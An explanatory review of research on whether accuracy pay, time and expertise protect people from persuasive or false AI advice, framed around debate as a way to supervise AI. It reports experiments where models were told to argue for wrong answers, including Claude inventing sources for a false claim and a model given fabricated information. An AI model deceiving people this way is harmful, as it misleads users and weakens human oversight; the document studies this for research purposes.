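# How incentives, time and expertise change people's susceptibility to persuasive AI

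## How could a judge's pay, time and knowledge change what an argument does?

Most of the evidence that an AI's arguments or advice can lead people to believe false things comes from online participants, many of whom researchers recruit and pay through a service called Prolific. A typical participant earns a small fee, spends a few minutes on the task and loses almost nothing by getting the answer wrong. By contrast, a chemist judging an AI's claim about a reaction might have relevant training, a free afternoon to spend on the question and a reputation that suffers if she gets it wrong. An argument that persuades the online participant might fail on the chemist, or it might work just as well or better.

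The difference matters because debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, relies on people to judge AI arguments. (Throughout, a judge is the person who hears the arguments or advice and gives the answer, whether a survey participant or an expert.) In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Developers would train the debaters to win. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) repeat that the scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, liars lose and training favours honesty, but if judges believe well-made falsehoods even when an opponent objects, training favours the falsehoods.

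Much of the evidence from online participants comes from simpler, one-sided persuasion studies, in which a single persuader, human or AI, argues for one position and nobody answers. In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions, which is a little closer to supervision. Michael and colleagues gave their consultants the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of training an AI on human ratings, where the AI may learn to sound truthful without being so. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that ordinary use has the same structure, since a person usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

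A finding from a one-sided study might not carry over to debate because debate adds an opponent, or because the judges differ, for example in their pay, time or knowledge. These three are possible moderators, meaning conditions that change the size of another effect, here the effect of an argument on a judge.

### When people weigh arguments

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct opinions but cannot scrutinise every message. People "elaborate", or think carefully about the information relevant to an issue, only when they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. Ability includes relevant knowledge and freedom from distraction. Otherwise, people rely on cues such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. In an AI's answer, likely cues are fluent prose and an air of expertise. Petty and Cacioppo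 call careful thought the central route to persuasion and reliance on cues the peripheral route, and they treat the two as ends of a continuum.

They illustrate this with a multiple-choice exam. A student who has studied relates each option to what he knows. One who doesn't care or doesn't know the material goes by rules like "*a* is seldom the correct answer". Not caring and not knowing look much the same from the outside, but a cash prize would only help with not caring.

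On this account, an accuracy incentive, a payment that depends on whether the judge's answer is correct, should increase motivation. Judges should then read more closely and rely less on cues, provided they can evaluate what they read. Petty and Cacioppo expect a motivated person without that ability to fall back on cues anyway. More time and knowledge should both increase ability. Time should help judges who have some reason to use it, and knowledge gives them something to check the argument against. If this is right, the effect of each condition depends on the others. An experiment could find that a bonus has no effect on hurried people who know nothing about the subject, and we would still learn little about how the same bonus affects an unhurried expert.

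Zhang and colleagues put a similar idea into a formula, for a person who checks one piece of an AI's argument. The chance of carrying out the check correctly is

*c* = *f*(*e*, *x*) · exp(−*l* / *r*(*x*))

where *e* is effort, *x* is expertise and *l* is the mental load of the check. Both *f* and *r* rise (or at least never fall) with expertise. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, no amount of effort lifts *c* above the second factor, and only more expertise or an easier check can raise that. Pay and time buy effort. On this model they run out of usefulness at a ceiling which they cannot move. Zhang and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and did not fit it to human data, so it sharpens the prediction without supporting it.

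Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective scrutiny from biased scrutiny. A couple choosing their first mortgage want the best loan, whichever bank offers it, whereas parents deciding whether their children are delinquents care what the answer is. Knowledge can also bias scrutiny if a person knows more about one side of the question. A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, proposes that personal stakes produce even-handed processing only in people who know little about the topic beforehand. An expert might therefore resist any argument that conflicts with what she already thinks, whether it is true or false.

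### Why attention might backfire

The same research also leads to the opposite prediction, that closer attention makes a false argument *more* persuasive. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 undergraduates a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Half were told that the exam might be introduced the next year, in time to affect them, and half that it would take ten years. Students heard either eight strong arguments, with statistics and data, or eight weak ones, with quotations and personal opinion. Some were told that the recording was based on a report by a commission under a Princeton professor, and others that it was based on a report by a high-school class.

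Students who might face the exam responded to the quality of the arguments, and the source made no significant difference to them. For the other students the source mattered and the quality of the arguments did not, at least not significantly. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements and celebrity endorsers. Chaiken (1980) had found something similar: involved participants moved further when they got six arguments, uninvolved ones when they liked the speaker. Petty and colleagues objected that anybody can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about a single one. The objection applies to long AI answers too. (Some psychologists, among them Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), prefer a single-route account of persuasion. The predictions here need only the weaker claim that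 effort and ability change what sways people.)

But the students with the most at stake were also the ones whom a strong case persuaded. Petty and colleagues also surveyed 18 students who heard no recording, and their attitudes averaged −0.18 on a standardised scale. Only two groups of listeners differed significantly from that baseline, and both were involved students who heard strong arguments (0.64 with the expert source, 0.61 with the high-school class). Uninvolved students who heard the same arguments averaged 0.40 with the expert source and −0.12 with the high-school class.

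Petty and colleagues counted arguments as "strong" if they had drawn mostly favourable thoughts from people in a pretest, whether or not they were true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information". Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, complained that this notion of quality confuses an argument's strength with its valence, roughly whether it puts the proposal in a good light. If an AI writes false arguments of the kind that attentive readers approve of, a bonus and an extra ten minutes could lead the judge to read them carefully and come away more convinced.

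The right prediction probably depends on whether the judge can find the flaw. Petty and Cacioppo expect objective scrutiny to expose the flaws in specious arguments, but warn that a person who seeks the truth may still fail to find it. If the flaw lies in a document that only the AI has read, the judge can't find it by scrutinizing the argument. Debate is supposed to fix this by giving someone else a reason to point out the flaw.

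The 1981 experiment cannot settle this, though. Its students had a stake in the *policy*, but they earned course credit whatever they answered, and there was no correct answer.

### Harm from false advice

Testing the predictions requires questions with known answers and three measures of judges' accuracy. Unaided accuracy, *U*, is the share of questions that judges answer correctly without advice or arguments. *T* is their accuracy when the advice is true, and *F* is their accuracy when it is false. Harm from false advice is *U* − *F*, with both measured under the same conditions. A moderator protects judges only if it shrinks that difference, so raising *F* is not enough if *U* rises by at least as much.

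The invented scores below show why. Each row is a percentage of correct answers, or a difference between two of them.

| Judges | *U* | *T* | *F* | Harm (*U* − *F*) | Gain from true advice (*T* − *U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus, more effort everywhere | 70 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Bonus, general distrust | 60 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Bonus, discrimination | 60 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 20 |

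In all three bonus rows *F* is 50, ten points better than without the bonus. A researcher who measured only *F* would conclude in each case that pay protects people. But in the "more effort everywhere" row, the bonus only makes judges try harder at the questions. They do better on the quiz but are no harder to fool, because false advice still lowers their score by 20 points.

The last two rows both halve the harm from wrong advice, but in different ways. Under general distrust, judges take less notice of all advice, so they also lose half the benefit of correct advice. Discrimination means following correct advice while rejecting wrong advice. If the adviser is right half the time, as in consultancy, distrustful judges average 60%, the same as with no adviser, and discriminating judges average 65%. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, distrustful judges score 68%, discriminating judges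 score 77%, and judges with no bonus, who trust the adviser more than distrustful judges do, score 76%. When people supervise an AI that is usually right, general distrust could easily reduce their accuracy more than trusting it too much would.

Extra checking involves the same trade-off. In the protocol that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the judge rejects a claim if any check fails, so each added check makes a false claim more likely to be caught but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one of their worked cases, a check done correctly lets a false claim through at most one time in five, and the judge does the first check correctly at least 98.5% of the time and later checks slightly less reliably. Their bounds then guarantee that a review of two to eleven checks accepts at most 10% of false claims and rejects at most 20% of true ones, but a twelfth check removes the guarantee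 for true claims.

In debate experiments, the judge often starts with no idea of the answer, so *U* is near chance. The judges whom Michael and colleagues recruited had not read the story in question and mostly began close to 50%. Dishonest human consultants then deceived them 40% of the time, which puts *F* at about 60% and makes the harm negative. The consultants could quote from the story and usually did, which presumably helped the judges. A harm figure from judges like these is not comparable with one from people who already knew most of the answers and so had more accuracy to lose.

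### One experiment or two, and how many judges

A difference in harm between a study of online participants and a study of experts can't simply be credited to expertise, because the two studies will also differ in their questions, their persuaders, their instructions and how plausible the wrong answers were. Michael and colleagues, for example, paid their judges, all New York University employees, by the hour whatever their score, and ranked them on a leaderboard. Nearly everything would be different in a Prolific survey. Conditions can also change within a single project. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy several months into data collection, and their pool of debaters changed during the study. They acknowledge this and partly control for it.

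Randomising within one study removes most of this. If a study randomly assigns the bonus and gives all judges the same questions and the same AI, the groups differ only by the bonus and by luck. Researchers can't randomly assign chemistry degrees, but they can show chemists and laypeople identical arguments.

A study needs more judges to measure how a bonus changes the harm from false advice than to measure the average harm with the same precision. Take a balanced two-by-two experiment with *N* judges, in which half get false advice and half get none, and half of each group can earn a bonus. The main effect is the average harm, a difference between two groups of *N*/2, and its standard error is 2σ/√*N*, where σ is the spread of individual scores. The interaction is the harm without a bonus minus the harm with one. It compares four groups of *N*/4, and its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice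 as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample. Detecting one half as big takes 16 times the sample, which is the figure in the title of Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

Put in numbers, with one question per judge, σ of about 0.5, an average harm of 20 points and the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

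| Harm without bonus | Harm with bonus | Interaction | Judges needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 196 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 784 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 3,136 |

Detecting the average harm takes 196 judges in every row. The same ratios appear in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, where the required sample rises from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from twice the main effect to half of it.

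Gelman's "half as big" is an assumption, and in a 2023 follow-up under the same title he works through the other cases. It seems a sensible starting point for pay, since *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* describes interactions as often modest in size. Suppose a team recruits 196 judges, enough to detect the average harm, and the bonus really cuts harm from 25 points to 15. The team has about a 10% chance of a significant result on the bonus. If it gets one, the estimate will exaggerate the true effect more than threefold on average, so a ten-point reduction in harm would be reported as about 34 points.

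The other mistake is to test the groups separately, find significant harm among unpaid judges and none among paid ones, and conclude that pay made the difference. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this inference among the reasons why so many underpowered interaction studies have seemed to work. A study needs to test the difference between the two harms, which has its own standard error. With a few hundred judges, the confidence interval for that difference will usually be wide enough to include both no protection from pay and a lot of it.

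## Who takes part in AI persuasion studies, and what do they stand to gain?

Three large projects give a good picture of the position of judges, the people being persuaded, in one-sided persuasion studies. All three recruited their judges through the online research platform Prolific. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue with people in the UK about politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had AI steer people towards right and wrong answers in a quiz.

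| Study | Judges' pay | Time talking | Screening and rules | What researchers measured | What a judge could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | Fixed fee, earned after two exchanges | 9 minutes on average | Short writing test | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | About £12 an hour | 14 minutes (median) | Engagement check, graded by GPT-4 | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | Nothing |
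| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | About £12 an hour, plus £1 | 10 minutes (median) | Engagement check, graded by GPT-4 | Share of the £1 given to charity | Up to £1, by choice |
| Liu and colleagues, quiz | £5 for about 29 minutes | 2 to 3 minutes a question | At least two messages a question, no web searches | Correct answers out of ten | A chance of a £10 prize |

The screening keeps out people who can't or won't write sensible messages, but it doesn't give the people who pass any reason to care whether their answer is right.

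Still, participants in the political study didn't all rush. They could have collected their fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people found the conversations engaging. That seems right, although people can enjoy arguing about housing policy without caring much who wins. Many participants were also used to this kind of study. The 76,977 participants reported were 42,357 different people, since the same person could take part in more than one of the study's three experiments.

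### Opinions have no correct answer to pay for

The political study ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 British policy issues, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

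A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by about 9 points out of 100, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message the same model wrote. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. OpenAI's later refinements mattered more, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, which was about the same size. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on average, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had started out disagreeing.

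The more persuasive versions also tended to make less accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and had an AI model with web search rate them, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the March version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

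The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They lean towards thinking that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes these models persuasive.

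All of this concerns the accuracy of what the AI wrote. The study doesn't measure the judges' accuracy, because a rating of 70 out of 100 for support of a health policy can't be marked wrong the way a claim about hospital waiting times can. Without correct answers, neither unaided accuracy nor harm from false advice can be measured, at least as defined earlier.

Opinions also have no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't pay participants for accuracy. They could have doubled the fee, but that would only have paid people more for taking part. The stakes were therefore low partly because of budget and partly because the questions asked for opinions. Researchers could instead ask factual questions about the AI's claims and pay for correct answers. They could also choose a policy that would affect the participants, as Petty and colleagues did with their exam, though even someone who cares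 a lot about tax loses nothing by moving ten points in a survey.

People who lose nothing by changing a rating may change it without much conviction. The expert study offers some evidence on this, because its researchers contacted their judges again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention, or by people saying what they thought researchers wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but the other 11 could have been sincere opinions that faded or opinions that people never really held.

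### The £1,000 prizes went to the persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 judges and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments used ten British policy questions. A judge talked by text to either a human or an AI, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without being told which.

The humans had every reason to try hard:

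| Persuader | Hourly pay | Bonus | Shift in judges' agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes of £250 to £1,000 for the top four | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 | The same prizes, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | The same prizes, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8.3 |
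| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | £30 | The same prizes, plus about £10 a conversation | 9.7 |
| AI | – | – | About 13 |

The judges earned about £12 an hour in every row, and none of them could win anything for judging well. At that rate, a judge earned about £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation, while an elite debater trying to persuade them earned £8.50 in bonus alone. The "highly incentivized humans" that Hackenburg and colleagues describe are the persuaders. They found that AI beats motivated experts at persuading people who have no financial reason to be careful. The £1,000 prizes were also for persuaders, so they are not evidence of how well AI persuades a judge with a lot to lose.

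The debaters were a very strong human comparison. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours researching them. None of the 275 people who argued policy in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average.

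The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the judge, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about one point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

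Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They applied both limits together, so it's unclear which mattered more. The restricted AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did.

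The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasion better (*R*² = 0.89) than the number of *accurate* claims did (*R*² = 0.75).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why making more claims persuades people more, but their data can't show which is right. Each new claim may persuade a little more, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, motivated judges should be harder to persuade, because the number of arguments is only a cue. If either of the first two is right, a more attentive judge might take in more of the claims and be persuaded more.

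Close attention may not have helped these judges, who showed little sign of being able to spot false claims. After each conversation they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and their ratings had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The judges weren't paid to catch falsehoods, so they might have done better if they had tried. But most people may be unable to tell whether a statistic about immigration is right by reading it, in which case a bonus would help only if it led them to check.

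The researchers found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among judges who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Because this compares AI with humans, it doesn't show whether knowledgeable judges were harder for AI to persuade. They might resist both kinds of persuader, or neither.

### A real pound, but no wrong answer

In the fourth experiment of the expert study, each of 2,888 judges received a £1 bonus and chose how much to keep and how much to give to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for the £1,000 prizes.

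People who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new pound and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect.

The money belonged to the judges, so being persuaded had a cost. This partly addresses the worry that people change their ratings just to please a researcher, since changing a rating is free but giving away money is not. But the cost was small. At £12 an hour, a pound is five minutes' pay, and people probably part more easily with a pound a researcher has just handed them than with one from their wages. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviour "consequential but low-stakes" and say the results might differ for large or recurring donations.

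The bigger difficulty is that giving to Save the Children isn't a mistake. A person who hears some true facts about the charity and donates 50p may be entirely happy with the decision. In the experiment, agreeing with the persuader cost people money, which gave them a reason to say no. An accuracy incentive makes being wrong cost money instead, which gives a judge a reason to find out whether the persuader is right. Supervision by debate would need this kind of motivation.

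### A quiz with prizes for accuracy

Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 people in the United States, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 served as human persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-option questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, and some asked for forecasts about the next two weeks, such as whether a share price would rise. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, for example by asking whether the Incas or the non-existent "Shiamesh" had no written language.

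Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that is now several generations old. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

The quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web, so they could usually check a claim only by asking the persuader about it. One was asked whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation. Claude, arguing for the wrong answer, mentioned historical documents that called him "Luther Martin". When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude named a monastery's registry and some early letters.

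Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 559 people and DeepSeek v3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. In the notation introduced earlier, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Persuader | Unaided (*U*) | With true advice (*T*) | With false advice (*F*) | Harm (*U* − *F*) | Gain (*T* − *U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
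| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 15.1 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 |

Claude was about twice as harmful as a human persuader when it argued for wrong answers. A second experiment replicated the harm with DeepSeek but had no human persuaders. Compared with the first experiment's human persuaders on the question types that both experiments used, DeepSeek was significantly better at misleading people but no better at steering them to the right answer.

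The figure of 15.1 points for the harm from Claude may be too low. Nobody knew the answers to the forecasting questions at the time, so the persuaders worked from recent trends, and the "wrong" answer they argued for sometimes turned out to be right. Without those questions, the harm was about 19 points. But it was 10.9 points when Liu and colleagues left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of unaided people got right, which suggests that much of the harm came from Claude talking people out of correct answers they would otherwise have given.

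Claude also made people more confident. People who worked alone reported an average confidence of 66.5% in their answers, compared with 78.9% for those who talked to Claude. Because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, the people who talked to it were about 69% accurate across all ten questions, slightly less than those who worked alone.

All of these quiz takers stood to gain something by being right, but not very much. They received £5 for about half an hour, and the 50 most accurate of the 708 who had a persuader won £10 each. Shared out evenly, that comes to about 71 pence a person, or 7 pence a question. It was also a contest, and contests motivate people unevenly. Somebody who expects to finish in the middle gains nothing from one more correct answer, whereas payment for each correct answer would reward everyone. (The people who worked alone had about twice the chance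 of a prize, 25 among 180, so *U* and *F* don't come from quite the same conditions. With sums this small it probably made little difference.)

Liu and colleagues present the quiz as having higher stakes than earlier studies of AI persuasion, which is fair. They also call it low-stakes in another sense, because people risk little socially by changing their minds about a trivia question. They think this could make persuasion easier or harder.

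Claude's influence shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, and that lead fell by about a point with each further question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points a question. The decline came mainly from false advice. The rate at which people followed Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points a question, or roughly 14 points between the first question and the last, while the rate at which they followed its correct advice barely changed. People seem to have become better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

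They did so without feedback, because the researchers revealed the answers only at the end. One explanation is that people noticed Claude arguing for wrong answers on questions they already knew. After a question on which someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. There was no such drop with human persuaders. These analyses were exploratory, and ten questions gave people little time to learn about their persuader. Studies of repeated advice better test whether people keep learning whom to distrust.

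These data can't show whether the prizes affected this or the amount of harm Claude did. Every quiz taker could win a prize, so the harm was measured only with a small incentive for accuracy. Without the prizes, it might have been 25 points or exactly the same. The quiz does show that a modest prize for accuracy isn't enough to make people immune.

Withdrawing the prizes from half of each group probably wouldn't have settled the matter either. The harm from Claude had a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between the harms with and without prizes would have had a standard error twice as large, 5.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the prizes, Liu and colleagues would have needed the harms to differ by about 15 points, for example 23 points without prizes and 8 with them. Only experiments that randomise accuracy pay among enough judges can show whether it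 has an effect like that.

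## Does paying for correct answers help people reject false AI advice?

Few experiments have randomly assigned which participants are paid for correct answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a paper on over-reliance on AI, calls the effect of incentives on people who receive AI advice "largely unexplored". The best evidence comes from two sets of experiments, one with film trivia and one with reasoning problems.

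Both sets of experiments study advice, which isn't always an attempt to persuade. Liu and colleagues told Claude to persuade people in their quiz, and it could change its argument when somebody objected, whereas a chatbot that answers "the turtle is grey" hasn't been told to win anyone over. Experiments with such advice can show whether pay makes people less willing to take an AI's word, but they reveal less about whether pay helps people resist an argument designed to survive scrutiny. A bare answer contains little to scrutinise, so even a careful person can judge it only by what they already know. Extra attention to a well-made false argument could also make people more likely to believe it, as it might have for the involved students whom Petty and colleagues studied.

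### Film trivia with an AI that is nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people on Prolific six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about, because language models learn mostly from text and tend to invent an answer when that text doesn't cover the question. The model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In two experiments where pay didn't depend on the answers, access to the AI cut "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% in one and from 44% to 3% in the other.

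Studies 2, 3 and 4, with 812, 843 and 853 participants, added payment for correct answers. Half the participants in each study could get AI advice. Within each half, some people received only a flat fee of £0.30, while others also gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The advice for each question came from the same three recorded answers in both payment groups.

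In Studies 2 and 3, people had to click to see the advice, whereas in Study 4 it appeared beside every question. In Study 2, people were told about the payment once, at the start, and rated their confidence after each answer. In Studies 3 and 4, they were reminded of the payment on every question and did not rate their confidence.

The table gives percentages of all responses, with harm in percentage points.

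| Study | Accuracy pay | Unaided (*U*) | With false advice (*F*) | Harm (*U* − *F*) | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 27.6 | 10.0 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 33.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 21.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | No | 27.8 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 31.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 26.9 | 16.0 | 10.9 | 40.7 | 7.8 |
| 4 | No | 27.1 | 7.2 | 19.9 | 34.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Yes | 27.1 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 39.3 | 7.1 |

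Without accuracy pay, people seem to have copied the AI almost every time. Two of the AI's 18 recorded answers contained an answer the researchers had listed as acceptable (a green turtle, and a white football kit, though with the wrong trim). Someone who copied everything would have scored between 6% and 11%, depending on how the graders treated the kit. The groups with AI but no accuracy pay scored between 7.2% and 10.5%.

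Pay raised accuracy with false advice in all three studies, by 5.5 to 7.3 points. In Study 2 it also raised unaided accuracy by almost as much, so the harm barely changed. This is the "more effort everywhere" pattern from the invented scores earlier. In Studies 3 and 4, pay did nothing for people without AI, so the whole improvement counts as a reduction in harm, of 6.4 and 7.1 points. (At one point Marcoccia and colleagues write that pay helped in Study 4 when the AI was *unavailable*, but their figures show the opposite.)

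Chance, rather than the reminders, could easily explain the better result in Studies 3 and 4, since the reductions in Studies 2 and 3 differ by only about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4. Averaging all three studies, with more weight on the more precise estimates, gives a reduction of 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 8. The average harm without pay was about 18 points, so paying a few cents a question removed roughly a quarter of it. This figure is tentative because the analyses of correct answers were exploratory, and the main hypothesis that Marcoccia and colleagues registered in advance concerned "I don't know" responses.

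Part of the reduction probably came from paid people asking for less advice. In Study 2, they requested it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid people. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. But in Study 4 everyone was shown the advice, and pay reduced the harm by at least as much, so some people must have looked at the AI's answer and given a different one.

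These experiments don't show whether participants got better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI gave almost no good advice. A participant who ignored the AI completely would have had nearly the same results as one who followed only its good advice.

Paid participants might also have looked the answers up. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people consulted other sources. When they tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but frequently got the others right. A participant could therefore often have rejected the false advice by asking another chatbot, without judging the advice itself. If this happened, pay still protected people, but it did so by leading them to a better source. A judge in a debate couldn't do this if no available source answered the question.

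### Why pay didn't bring back "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues expected pay to make people say "I don't know" more often, and expected the AI to weaken that effect. The second prediction failed. In Study 3, for instance, pay raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI had reduced the rate to almost zero, so even with pay it remained far below the rate with neither AI nor pay.

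The payment rule helps explain this. A correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong answer loses 10 cents, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so answering is worthwhile only for people who are more than 50% sure. In Study 2, the average confidence of paid people was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. Someone who is 73.5% sure expects to gain almost 5 cents by answering, so caring more about the money gives them no reason to say "I don't know". Yet paid people with AI were right only 17% of the time.

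Paying people barely reduced this overconfidence. Among people with AI, average confidence was 75.9 without pay and 2.4 points lower with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An accuracy incentive rewards people for acting sensibly on what they believe, but it corrects the belief only if the extra effort gives them some reason to doubt it. People can find very few such reasons in a confident sentence about a turtle.

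Under the stated payment rule, paid people with AI would have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, while paid people without it would have lost 3 to 7 cents. Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would have done better than either group's average.

Counting only correct answers also understates the AI's harm if a wrong answer is worse than none, as it often is when a judge can ask for more evidence or pass the question on. In Study 3, unpaid people answered 41% of the questions wrongly without AI and 88% with it. For paid people, the figures were 32% and 76%. The AI added 47 percentage points of wrong answers without pay and 44 with pay. In Study 4, it added 53 points without pay and 45 with pay. Pay still reduced the harm on this measure, but by a smaller share than when only correct answers are counted.

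### Reasoning problems with advice that is sometimes right

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which makes it possible to see whether people could tell the two apart. Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

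Each problem had a GPT-4o chat window beside it, which people could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People then typed in their own answer.

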